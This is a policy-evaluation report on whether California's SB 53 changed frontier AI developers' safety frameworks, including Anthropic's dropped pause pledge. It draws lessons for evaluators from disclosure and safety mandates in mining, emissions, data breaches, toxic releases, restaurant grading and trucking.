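The case that SB 53 caused a firm to change its framework looks strongest for xAI. xAI (2025) updated its framework two days before the law took effect, stated that it complied with the law, and cited the section of the California code. It also changed the title to nearly match the statute's term, "frontier AI framework". A revision made at a random time in the year after August 2025 would have had about a 4 per cent chance of falling in the last two weeks of December, and no European deadline fell in those weeks.

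This is close to smoking-gun evidence that SB 53 prompted the revision, but it doesn't show that xAI promised anything new. The August version, which METR quotes, introduced its scope with a sentence about "two major categories of AI risk", and the December version opens its scope section with almost the same words under the new title. One reused sentence doesn't prove that xAI only relabelled the old document, but an evaluator should compare each commitment in the two versions before crediting the law with more than a new title and a citation.

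Anthropic already had a voluntary framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), so a wish to reassure customers can't easily explain why it wrote a second, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic describes the second as its framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major developer to set out how it would comply. SB 53 almost certainly led Anthropic to write the framework by then, but the law's effect on the content is less clear, because Anthropic says that much of it reflects practices it has followed for years.

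The best evidence of SB 53's effect on content is a later change to Anthropic's voluntary policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks from that policy in February 2026, along with references to cyber operations. Anthropic's compliance framework, as the company described it in December, covers all of these. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes them too, so Anthropic could drop them more easily from its own policy than from the legal document. If they are still in the compliance framework, the law has probably preserved coverage that Anthropic would otherwise have cut. But a company can keep a paragraph about nuclear risk with almost no effort, so the evaluator also needs to know whether Anthropic still runs the tests.

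OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is harder to attribute as a whole to one law, because it serves as both the company's framework under SB 53 and its public summary for the EU Code of Practice. OpenAI (2026) published it almost five months after SB 53 took effect and about two months before the European Commission could begin issuing fines. That timing fits a response to the EU rules better than a response to SB 53.

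The document's parts can still be traced to their sources. Its definition of severe harm includes SB 53's figures of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The definition also covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference, which SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention, so that section was probably written to meet the European code. The thresholds for biological and chemical weapons repeat the wording of OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework almost exactly, so neither law is needed to explain them.

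The additions are also the vaguest parts. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and applies the same word to most of its risk levels for loss of control. The two laws seem to have led OpenAI to write about more dangers, but they did not make it commit to much on the new ones.

A large developer that published its first safety framework in January 2026 would be good evidence that SB 53 had an effect, but twelve companies already had one, so few candidates remained. Williams and Freund gave the same total in early 2026, though they may have relied on METR's list. Looking for first-time publishers will become more useful as new companies pass the compute threshold.

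The documents strongly support the claim that SB 53 changed when some developers published frameworks and how they labelled them. They moderately support the claim that it widened or preserved the list of topics the frameworks cover. There is little sign that it made the promises firmer. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that all five developers had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. This is roughly what one would expect, because SB 53 requires only a description of the developer's approach.

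Google DeepMind's and Meta's updates need the same line-by-line analysis. For all five companies, versions from before July 2026 are the most useful, because the attack on Hugging Face gave developers a new reason to revise their frameworks.

### Why did Anthropic drop its pledge to pause?

On 24 February 2026, eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic replaced its RSP with version 3.0, which dropped the company's earlier pledge to stop developing and deploying more capable models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place first. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic also moved some demanding future safeguards, including protection of model weights against theft by governments, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic kept the safeguards already in place and added public risk reports every three to six months and a "roadmap" of safety goals.

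SB 53 could have weakened the best-known safety promise in the industry, because the threat of fines for broken promises gives large developers a reason to promise less. If the law did have this effect, legislators should know about it.

The main rival explanation is competition. A company that pauses alone falls behind competitors that don't, and it has more to lose by keeping its pledge as the competition gets closer.

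Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons of its own. First, its capability thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial it supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models had arrived by the time such studies finished. The second reason is a political climate hostile to regulation. The third, the difficulty of meeting the highest safety requirements alone, is close to the competitive explanation.

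The timing fits both explanations, so it barely helps us choose between them. A better test is whether SB 53 applied to the pledge. If fear of enforcement was the motive, the pledge should have been in a document that the state could enforce. It apparently wasn't, since two months earlier Anthropic had named the Frontier Compliance Framework as its framework for SB 53 and described the RSP as voluntary. If so, the company could have broken its pledge to pause without violating its legal framework.

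The legal explanation nearly fails this hoop test, but it doesn't fail outright, because no court has decided whether a company can separate the two documents this cleanly. SB 53 also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and a cautious lawyer might worry that an unkept pledge would count as one. But the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small compared with the cost of halting work on a frontier model.

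The pledge's history also favours competition as the explanation. Williams and Freund point out that the pledge always had an escape clause. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second version, from October 2024, let it do so whenever a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic made this change, which weakened the pledge, nearly a year before Newsom signed SB 53.

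Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) continues in the same direction, with an appendix on commitments related to competitors. According to Williams and Freund, the company will now go beyond its basic safeguards only if other developers do the same or if it has a clear lead. Fear of a Californian fine would not explain that condition.

Some of the new text fits the legal explanation. Anthropic describes the goals in its roadmap as public targets that it will grade itself on, not as hard commitments, and a company worried about liability might write that way. But a company worried about competition would want the same flexibility. The new risk reports count against the legal explanation, because a company trying to reduce its legal exposure would probably not volunteer long, detailed statements about catastrophic risk.

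Anthropic's public statements are only weak evidence that competition caused its decision. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost cites a company statement to Business Insider about "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. These statements and the company's own post all come from Anthropic, which has an interest in how people see the decision. A company that had acted on legal advice would probably have given the same public reasons. If the chance of Anthropic giving these reasons is 0.95 if competition caused the decision and 0.7 if legal advice did, the statements would raise the probability of competition from 0.5 to only about 0.58.

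Competition is the better explanation on the public record, mainly because of the 2024 escape clause and the pledge's place in a voluntary policy. Anthropic argues that falling behind would leave it unable to do safety research, while a sceptic would say that it wanted the revenue. The public record can't distinguish these competitive motives, because either would lead to the same revision. A full internal draft of version 3.0 from before SB 53 was introduced would nearly rule out the legal explanation, and an internal memo advising the company to delete the pledge because of SB 53 would nearly prove it.

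The law may still encourage weaker promises in a less visible way. Anthropic and OpenAI each now keep a legal framework alongside a voluntary policy. OpenAI says its legal framework meets baseline requirements and its voluntary policy sometimes goes further. A developer that feared enforcement would put its firmest promises in the voluntary document, where it could drop them more safely. But a developer might also want a separate legal document because several governments ask for similar information. The best test of the enforcement hypothesis is the separation in December, two months before the pledge disappeared. An evaluator could count the breakable commitments on each topic in Anthropic's RSP 2.2 and in its compliance framework. If the legal document is consistently softer on topics that both cover, that would support the hypothesis.

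The case also bears on Anthropic's argument that SB 53 would keep developers from quietly abandoning transparency practices as competition intensified. Anthropic announced and explained the February change, but SB 53 probably didn't require the explanation, since its duty to justify changes applies to the framework developers publish to comply with the law. That duty can't stop developers from weakening their other documents.

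The loss of the pledge does not by itself show that risk increased. Williams and Freund doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they note that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous threshold, because the admission could have forced a costly halt. If they are right, the revision removed a promise that the company might not have kept and made honest reporting easier. They still worry that the revision makes the release of an unacceptably risky model more likely, and that other developers will copy the weaker promises without the added reporting.

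Anthropic issued versions 3.1 to 3.3 of the policy in April and May 2026, and METR's *Published company policies* also lists a version 3.4. If Anthropic restored a firm pledge once its rivals made similar ones, that would support the competitive explanation.

### Asking experts how much the risk fell

Even when evaluators can trace a decision to a law, they still don't know how much the law reduced the risk of catastrophe. To estimate this, they can use *expert elicitation*, a structured way of collecting experts' probability estimates. It is more reliable than asking a panel whether the law "works", because each expert has to answer the same precise question without first hearing what the others think.

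The question should specify an event, a date and a counterfactual. One version is "What is the probability that, by the end of 2030, a model from a developer covered by SB 53 contributes to a catastrophe as the law defines it? What would it be if California had never passed SB 53 and everything else had started out the same?"

The evaluator should then choose experts, including people who study AI safety, security and regulation, some who doubt that the law helps, and some who doubt that the risk is large. Independent experts are hard to find in such a small field. Three contributors to *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report by Ziosi and others, have since moved, one to Anthropic, one to OpenAI and one to the California office that receives incident reports under SB 53. Excluding everyone with such ties would remove much of the expertise, so it is better to publish the ties and check whether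 answers differ by employer.

Each expert should first answer privately, giving a best estimate, a range and their reasoning. The evaluator then circulates the answers without names, lets the group discuss them, and asks everyone to answer again in private. The discussion can correct misunderstandings, such as the belief that SB 53 requires audits. Keeping the second round private makes it easier for a junior researcher to disagree with a famous one.

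Suppose five experts estimate that SB 53 reduced the risk by −5, 0, 5, 10 and 65 per cent, where the negative figure means the law made things slightly worse, perhaps through false reassurance. The average is 15 per cent, but no expert gave that figure, and it depends mostly on one person's estimate. Reporting only the median, 5 per cent, would hide that person's view that the law was a great success. The evaluator should publish all five estimates with the reasons behind them. If the optimist believes the law stopped two dangerous releases that the others have never heard of, the evaluator should then check whether it did.

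Experts can also agree on how much a law reduced a risk but disagree on how large the risk was beforehand. Suppose two experts both think SB 53 cut the risk by a tenth, but one puts the original risk at 0.1 per cent and the other at 10 per cent. The first would estimate a reduction of 0.01 percentage points and the second 1 percentage point, a hundred times as much. A report that gave only the percentage-point reductions would make their disagreement about AI risk look like a disagreement about SB 53.

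Expert estimates can help legislators who have to decide before better evidence exists, but they can't replace observed outcomes. The experts have read the same frameworks and incident reports as the evaluator, so 30 experts who agree are not 30 independent observations. If they assume that published frameworks lead to safer decisions, their estimates will reflect that assumption. Citing those estimates as proof that frameworks work is then circular reasoning. Evaluators also have almost no way to check the experts' record on AI catastrophes.

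Evaluators can partly deal with this by asking the same experts for predictions that can be checked soon. For example, experts could predict how many critical safety incidents California's first annual report will contain, and how long independent testers will need to defeat the safeguards of the leading models at the end of 2027. An expert who expected SB 53 to make safeguards much stronger, and then sees no improvement, should lower their estimate of how much the law reduced the risk. Good short-term forecasts don't guarantee good judgement about catastrophes, but repeated failures are a reason to give an expert's other estimates less weight.

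## Lessons from mandatory disclosure in other sectors

Frontier AI developers are few and the laws that cover them are new, but other industries have had disclosure rules for decades. Researchers have compared thousands of mines, factories and restaurants before and after companies had to publish information about them. Several studies found improvements of roughly 6 to 13 per cent. But two of the most celebrated successes look much weaker on closer inspection, and evaluators of AI rules can learn at least as much from how people misjudged them.

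### Mine safety records that were already public

In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by adding a section on mine safety to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banks. Companies that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, must now list in them the serious safety citations government inspectors have issued at their mines. If an inspector finds an imminent danger, the company must announce it within four business days.

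The mine safety regulator had posted the same information on its website since 2000, usually within a day of an inspection. But few people visited the site, and it often listed a mine under a subsidiary's name, which made it hard to tell which company was responsible. The new rule therefore tested whether already public information has more effect when companies must report it to investors.

*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016 working paper, revised and published in a journal in 2017) used data from 2002 to 2013 to compare about 2,700 mines whose owners had to report with about 23,500 whose owners did not. After the rule, citations per hour of inspection fell by 11 per cent at the covered mines relative to the others.

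Inspectors might have become more lenient once a citation could embarrass a company in front of its shareholders. To check this, the team looked at minor citations, which companies did not have to report. If inspectors had been downgrading serious violations, minor citations should have risen, but they fell too.

Injuries that led to at least a week off work, permanent disability or death fell by 13 per cent. The team counted only these because a mine can't easily hide them. At a mine with 1,000 full-time workers, the effect would be about two fewer serious injuries a year. But coal mines also produced 7.1 per cent less per hour of work, a loss the team valued at about 0.9 per cent of revenue.

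The main weakness is that the covered mines belonged to companies with publicly traded securities, while most of the others were privately owned. Public anger after the disaster might have put more pressure on the covered mines even without the rule. To test this, Christensen and colleagues looked at a 2006 safety law that Congress had also passed after fatal accidents but that applied to every mine. The two groups responded to that law in the same way, which makes the rival explanation less likely, though the 2010 disaster could still have affected them differently.

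Investors' reactions help explain why republishing the records made a difference. Before the rule, share prices barely moved when the regulator posted an imminent-danger order on its website. After the rule, share prices fell by an average of 0.7 per cent over the five trading days from the date of the order, although this result was only just distinguishable from chance. Mutual funds also cut their holdings in companies that had announced these orders, and funds that advertised socially responsible investing cut them the most.

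This study offers some support for the view that SB 53 could work even where it only makes developers republish what they had already disclosed, but it better supports a rule that makes companies publicise other people's findings. The mining companies had to republish the findings of government inspectors, whereas SB 53 has no inspectors and a safety framework is the developer's own account of itself.

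### Greenhouse gases and plants outside the rule

Since 2010, American facilities that emit more than 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year have had to report their emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency, which publishes them. In a 2021 working paper, *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, Lavender Yang, Nicholas Muller and Pierre Liang compared power plants that had to report with plants that did not. They found that emission rates at the reporting plants fell by about 7 per cent relative to the others.

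They also found that some companies had moved emissions around. Owners with plants on both sides of the threshold shifted emissions from the plants that had to report to those that did not. A comparison of the two groups would then exaggerate the rule's benefit, as an invented example shows:

| | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant that must report | 100,000 tonnes | 93,000 tonnes | −7% |
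| Plant below the threshold | 20,000 tonnes | 24,000 tonnes | +20% |
| Whole company | 120,000 tonnes | 117,000 tonnes | −2.5% |

The published figures would show a 7 per cent fall. An evaluator who used the smaller plant as the comparison group would estimate an even larger effect, of 27 percentage points. But total carbon dioxide emissions would have fallen by only 2.5 per cent.

Since 2013, Britain has required companies listed on the main London market to state their company-wide greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. In *The Impact of Carbon Disclosure Mandates on Emissions and Financial Operating Performance*, published in 2021, Benedikt Downar and colleagues compared these companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe that had no such duty. They used emissions data from the EU's carbon trading system, in which independent verifiers check each plant's figures, rather than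 the annual reports. British companies' emissions fell by about 8 per cent relative to the others, with no clear loss of profit.

Britain introduced a minimum carbon price for power stations in the same year, so an evaluator has to exclude its effect from the estimate. The trading system also capped the total emissions of all the plants in it. If British plants emitted less, they could sell their spare permits to plants in other countries, and Europe's total emissions might not have changed.

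An AI developer could shift risk in a similar way. It could run its most dangerous experiments on models below the compute threshold, or give a risky job to a model that it uses only internally. An evaluator who looked only at models with published reports would see an improvement. Measuring incidents and safeguards across the whole company is more reliable.

### Data breaches

In 2003, California began requiring companies to tell people when a security breach had exposed their personal data, and most other states later passed similar laws. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used the different start dates to estimate the laws' effect. It compared states with and without a law, using consumers' identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission between 2002 and 2009. On average, the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches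 by about 6 per cent.

The estimate relies on complaints, and someone who receives a letter about a breach is more likely to check their bank statements, discover a theft and report it, which would hide some of the law's benefit. National companies may also have notified customers in states that had no law yet. Because of both problems, the true effect may have been larger than 6 per cent.

Breach notification is the closest of these precedents to SB 53's duty to report incidents. The main difference is that a breach notice goes to the people affected, such as a bank customer who can cancel a card the same afternoon, while a critical safety incident report goes confidentially to a state office that can't order the developer to change anything.

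### Toxic chemicals: when less reporting looks like less pollution

The Toxics Release Inventory is the best-known disclosure rule in environmental policy. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American factories must report how much of each listed chemical they release into the air, water and ground, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures. The rule doesn't limit releases, but reported releases fell steeply during the 1990s, and many people took this as proof that publicity alone could clean up an industry.

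A factory has to report a chemical only if it handles enough of it in a year, usually 25,000 pounds if it makes or processes the chemical and 10,000 pounds if it uses it in some other way. These thresholds depend on how much the factory handles, not on how much it releases. A factory that drops just below the threshold can stop reporting, and its releases then disappear from the national total, although it may still be releasing almost as much as before.

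Suppose ten factories each process 26,000 pounds of a solvent and release 5,000 pounds of it, for a reported total of 50,000 pounds. The next year, three of them each process 24,000 pounds and release about 4,600. Those three are now below the reporting threshold, so the published total falls by 30 per cent, to 35,000 pounds, although actual releases have fallen by only about 2 per cent.

In *What Do We Really Know?* (2008), Lori Bennear estimated that the reporting threshold could account for up to about 40 per cent of the decline in reported releases in Massachusetts. This is an upper limit, because some of the factories that stopped reporting may really have stopped polluting. Even so, an evaluator who assumed that the whole published decline was real could have greatly overstated the rule's success.

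An evaluator can at least show how large the error might be by calculating the total twice. In the example, the total is 35,000 pounds if the three factories that stopped reporting released nothing, and 50,000 if they released as much as in their last report. If the evaluator's conclusion depends on which figure is right, someone has to find out what those factories are still releasing.

AI developers could also fall outside a reporting rule without becoming safer. Suppose a developer reports five incidents involving a model above the compute threshold, then replaces it with a more efficient model below the threshold. It would not have to report incidents involving the new model, however badly that model behaved. An evaluator should therefore keep a list of every developer and model the rule has ever covered, and find out why any of them stop being covered.

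Factories that keep reporting can also submit wrong figures, because the inventory lets them estimate their releases instead of measuring them. Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton tested these estimates in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006) by comparing the releases that factories reported with the concentrations of the same chemicals at government air monitors. Large drops in reported releases did not always come with similar drops in the monitored concentrations.

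This mismatch doesn't prove that any factory lied. A monitor also picks up chemicals from traffic and from businesses too small to report, and its readings change with the wind. De Marchi and Hamilton therefore added a second test, based on the first digits of the numbers. In many collections of figures that range from very small to very large, the first digit is *d* with a probability of:

log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

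Benford's law predicts that about 30 per cent of the figures should start with a 1, and fewer than 5 per cent with a 9. People who invent or guess numbers tend to use the high digits too often. The monitor readings followed the expected pattern, but the factories' figures for lead and nitric acid, two heavily regulated chemicals, did not. The test can't distinguish lying from guessing or rounding, but it suggests that the figures were least reliable where companies had the most reason to look good.

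Benford's law needs hundreds of figures, so it won't help with the handful of incident reports that California can expect each year. Checking reported emissions against air monitor readings is the more useful precedent. For AI, evaluators can check companies' reports against evidence from independent testers and the victims of incidents.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station aired hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later Los Angeles County passed a law on hygiene grades, and from 16 January 1998 its inspectors gave every restaurant they visited a card with a letter grade. Each city in the county could decide whether displaying the card was mandatory or voluntary.

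Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) found that restaurant hygiene grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5 per cent and reduced hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20 per cent. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue had not responded to its hygiene score, but afterwards a restaurant with an A earned about 5 per cent more than one with a B.

The hospital figures were the strongest part of the case because neither restaurants nor inspectors produced them. Scores might have risen only because inspectors became more lenient, but lenient scoring would not have reduced hospital admissions.

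The reported fall in illness was very influential. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grades after 2003. Officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61 per cent of the policy debates identified in the paper, yet nobody re-examined the finding for almost 15 years.

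Ho and his co-authors began by assuming that the original Los Angeles study was right. They were designing a randomised trial of restaurant grades in Seattle and the surrounding county, and planned to use hospital admissions as a main outcome. But admissions were so few and erratic that the trial would probably have missed even a 20 per cent effect. To find out why Los Angeles had been different, they collected hospital records for 1983 to 2009, whereas the original study had used 1995 to 1999. They also gathered reports of laboratory-confirmed illnesses, which are far more common than admissions.

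### What overturned the finding

The longer records showed that Southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history just before the original study's data began. Health officials traced much of it to contaminated eggs, apparently from a single large ranch. Cases peaked around 1994 and then fell, probably in part because egg producers adopted testing, vaccination and stricter hygiene. Los Angeles introduced its grades during this decline.

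The original study compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, and the outbreak had largely spared the north of the state. Illness therefore fell faster in Los Angeles for a reason that had nothing to do with restaurants. Neighbouring Orange County is a better comparison, since it had the same outbreak and did not grade its restaurants. Ho and colleagues give these rates of salmonella per 100,000 people:

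| Year | Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grades begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Between 1997 and 1999 the salmonella rate fell by 8.2 in Los Angeles and by slightly more, 9.3, in neighbouring Orange County. These figures therefore show no benefit from Los Angeles's grades.

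The team confirmed this with a placebo test, which applies a method to a place where the policy did not change. They reran the original study's model as if the rest of Southern California had introduced grades in 1998. The estimated effect should have been zero, but it was a drop in hospital admissions of about a quarter, almost exactly the same as the estimate for the real grades in Los Angeles. Because the method detects an effect where there was no policy, it can't show that the real grades worked.

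There was also a mistake in the model. Jin and Leslie had used other digestive illnesses, such as ulcers, as a second comparison, because clean kitchens should not affect them. The correct calculation takes the change in food-borne admissions in Los Angeles, subtracts the change elsewhere, and then subtracts the same difference for the other illnesses. With the rest of Southern California as the comparison, and changes measured in logarithms (so that −0.19 is a fall of about 17 per cent), this gives:

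(−0.19 − (−0.19)) − (0.08 − 0.09) ≈ 0.01

The effect is practically zero. But the original model assumed that both kinds of illness followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. In fact food-borne admissions fell while the others rose, and the model replaced both trends with a single average of −0.05:

(−0.20 − (−0.05)) − (0.09 − (−0.05)) = −0.29

Because of this mistake, the model produced an apparent fall of about 25 per cent even though the two regions were nearly identical. When the team corrected the mistake but kept all of California as the comparison, they still found a fall of 14 to 18 per cent over the original five years. The effect disappeared only when they also accounted for the outbreak.

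### The dispute over spillovers

In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion that illness had declined in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. They acknowledged that the decline was clear only in comparison with central and northern California, and was not significant in comparison with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades may also have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties, which could explain the difference.

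Spillover is a reasonable objection in principle, since it did blur the studies of European privacy law. *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* (Handan-Nader and Ho, 2019) gives several reasons to doubt that spillover from Los Angeles explains the decline in illness elsewhere in Southern California. The decline began in 1994, more than three years before the grades. Southern California covers over 55,000 square miles, so few people in its outer counties would have eaten in Los Angeles. A spillover should also have been weaker and slower than the effect in Los Angeles itself, but illness fell by the same amount and at the same time in Los Angeles and the rest of Southern California.

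The original study's figures add to the doubt about timing. Inspectors needed months to visit more than 20,000 restaurants, and in the first three months of 1998 restaurants had no card to display on about 85 per cent of the days that Jin and Leslie counted. It is hard to see how the cards could already have been protecting diners in San Diego by then.

When Handan-Nader and Ho added 1993 and 1994 to the analysis, Los Angeles was clearly on a different path from northern California before the grades began. The shorter period didn't show this because it started after the outbreak's peak. The extra two years of data were available when Jin and Leslie did the original work, and including them would have revealed the problem at the start.

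The re-analysis suggests that nobody knows whether restaurant grades reduced illness in Los Angeles. With Southern California as the comparison and the model corrected, the estimated effect of compulsory cards over the original five years was zero, but the 95 per cent range ran from a fall of about 18 per cent to a rise of about 22 per cent, so a substantial benefit is possible. In an earlier summary of their work, Ho and colleagues acknowledged that better designs lack the power to detect even sizeable effects.

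They did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue, so the evidence that diners and restaurants responded to the cards still stands. But without the hospital figures, it is harder to rule out that inspectors became more generous. In *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho (2012) studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions and found serious problems with grading in practice. In New York, for example, inspectors differed so much that the grades were unreliable.

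An evaluator of SB 53 could easily repeat the Los Angeles mistake. Suppose safety incidents fall sharply in 2027 at American developers but not at Chinese ones. The American developers had just been through the attack on Hugging Face and the alarm that followed, so they would probably have tightened their test environments even without California's law, as the egg producers did. An evaluator who compared them with companies that never had the crisis would mistake the recovery for an effect of the law. To avoid this, the evaluator should use data that begin well before the crisis and run a placebo test.

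### When disclosure changes conduct

These cases suggest two conditions for disclosure to change what companies do, and a third for anyone to know that it did.

People who receive the information have to be able to act on it. Investors could sell shares in a company with dangerous mines, and a bank customer could cancel a card. How easily people come across the information also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure* (2018), a study with the review website Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that showing hygiene scores on Yelp reduced customers' intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12 per cent relative to others. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants reduced it by another 9 per cent and made those restaurants less likely to receive a second alert. The city had already scored these restaurants, so the change came from showing the scores where people choose a restaurant.

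The figures also have to be comparable. Mine inspectors used the same categories of violation everywhere, so readers could tell which companies had worse records. But if two restaurant inspectors would give the same kitchen different grades, a diner who chooses an A over a B may only be choosing the restaurant with the more lenient inspector.

Finally, someone other than the company has to measure the outcome. De Marchi and Hamilton used air monitors for this, and Downar and colleagues used verified emissions. The mining study only partly meets this condition, because inspectors recorded the citations but the mines reported their own injuries, under threat of prison for false reports.

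Only a few studies support these conditions, and nobody has tested how much each one matters. Meeting them doesn't guarantee a sound evaluation. The Los Angeles study used hospital records that no restaurant could influence, but its conclusion did not hold up because it had the wrong comparison group.

The AI rules meet the conditions only in part:

| Rule | Can someone act on the information? | Are the figures comparable? | Does someone else measure the outcome? |
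|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: frameworks and transparency reports | Partly; customers and investors can read them, and the Attorney General can sue over broken promises | No; the law sets no common tests | No |
| SB 53: incident reports | Barely; the office that receives them can't order changes | Partly; one legal definition, but the public sees only anonymised totals | No, unless a victim comes forward |
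| EU AI Act: duties for the largest models | Yes; the Commission can demand changes and impose fines | Partly; developers document the same topics but choose many of their own tests | Partly; the Commission can evaluate a model itself |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Partly; officials received the reports, but the reporting section did not make developers fix problems | Compute figures could have been; test results less so | No |

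The EU's rules come closest to meeting these conditions, if the Commission uses its power to evaluate models. California could most easily improve on the last condition. Bommasani and colleagues recommended legal protection for outside researchers who test AI models, which would let more people check developers' claims without depending on the developers' goodwill. Common tests would make California's figures easier to compare, but unless someone other than the developer runs the tests or checks the results, the figures would be no more reliable than the factories' estimates of their lead emissions.

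## Lessons from mandated safety and efficiency technology

Governments sometimes require a particular device or technical standard instead of disclosure. These mandates are usually easier to evaluate because the intended effect is clear and evaluators can look for it. Even so, each of the five mandates below was difficult to evaluate for a different reason.

### Truck logs: less of one risk, more of another

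American truck drivers may drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour working day, and must then take 10 hours off. For decades they recorded their hours on paper, which made violations easy to hide. Many were paid by the mile, which gave them a reason to hide violations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020). Since 18 December 2017, nearly all trucks have had to carry an electronic logging device, which connects to the engine and records driving time. The Department of Transportation expected the devices to prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year, according to the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*.

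*Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) tested that expectation with a difference-in-differences design, using about four million roadside inspections and every federally recordable crash from January 2017 to September 2018. Many of the largest trucking companies had installed the devices years earlier, so the mandate changed little for them, and eight of these companies served as the comparison group.

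Small firms broke the hours rules much less often after the mandate was strictly enforced. *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, published in MHL News, gives early figures for independent owner-operators. Inspectors found an intentional hours violation in 10.6 per cent of inspections before the mandate and in 6.0 per cent after strict enforcement began in April 2018. The real improvement may have been larger, because inspectors probably missed many forged paper logs in the earlier period.

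But owner-operators had 11.6 per cent more crashes a week in 2018 than in the same months of 2017, while the large companies had slightly fewer. After allowing for the amount of freight and the number of carriers, the team concluded that small firms' crashes had not fallen relative to large firms' and might have risen.

Faster driving is a likely reason. Drivers who can no longer stretch the working day have to cover more miles in an hour to earn the same money. Inspectors recorded 248 unsafe-driving violations a week by owner-operators in 2017, such as speeding or following too closely, and 356 a week in 2018. This was a rise of about 43 per cent, compared with 6.5 per cent for the large companies. In the final study, the rise for single-truck firms was 26 per cent, according to the University of Arkansas.

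Criminologists call it *offence displacement* when people commit less of a monitored offence and more of another. This can cancel a rule's benefit. Suppose tired drivers cause 10 of every 100 crashes and reckless drivers cause 40. If a device prevents a fifth of the crashes caused by tired drivers but increases those caused by reckless drivers by 5 per cent, it prevents two crashes and causes two others.

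The evidence for better compliance is much stronger than the evidence for more crashes, and not everyone accepts that speeding increased. An analyst quoted in CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate* compared the eight months before April 2018 with the eight months after and found a sharp fall in speeding violations across the industry. But his two periods cover different seasons, and the industry-wide total can fall even if violations by small firms rise. The study compared the same months in both years and separated firms by size, so it is the better guide to the firms the mandate affected most, although its data end only five months after strict enforcement began.

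The official evaluation of the electronic logging device mandate shows how easily a regulator can stop at measuring compliance. *The Electronic Logging Devices Oversight Report to Congress* (2023), by the federal truck-safety regulator FMCSA, found that the share of inspections with an hours-of-service violation fell from 1.19 per cent in December 2017 to 0.77 per cent in December 2021. FMCSA inferred that the risk of fatigue-related crashes had also fallen, but did not measure it. It acknowledged that new hours-of-service rules, pandemic exemptions and a drug-testing database had made the mandate's effect on safety hard to isolate.

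National death totals could not have answered the question either. According to the Congressional Research Service, crashes involving large trucks killed 4,761 people in 2017, so the 26 deaths that officials hoped to prevent were about 0.5 per cent of the total. Investigators also have no test for fatigue comparable to a blood-alcohol test, so they can't simply count the crashes that tired drivers cause.

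### Stability control: crashes the device should and should not prevent

Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels when a car starts to skid. It should therefore prevent crashes in which a driver loses control, but it can't stop another driver from hitting a car waiting at a red light. Evaluators at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety agency, used this difference to measure the device's effect.

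They compared car models just before and just after the manufacturer made stability control standard, and used crashes that the device should not affect as a control group. In an invented example, a model without the device has 200 loss-of-control crashes and 400 control crashes. The next version, with the device, has 120 and 480:

before: 200 / 400 = 0.5

after: 120 / 480 = 0.25

The ratio of loss-of-control crashes to other crashes has halved, so the device appears to have prevented half of the loss-of-control crashes. Their raw count fell by only 40 per cent because people drove the newer version of the vehicle more, which also led to more crashes of every other kind. Using those other crashes as a comparison adjusts for the amount of driving, even if nobody has recorded it.

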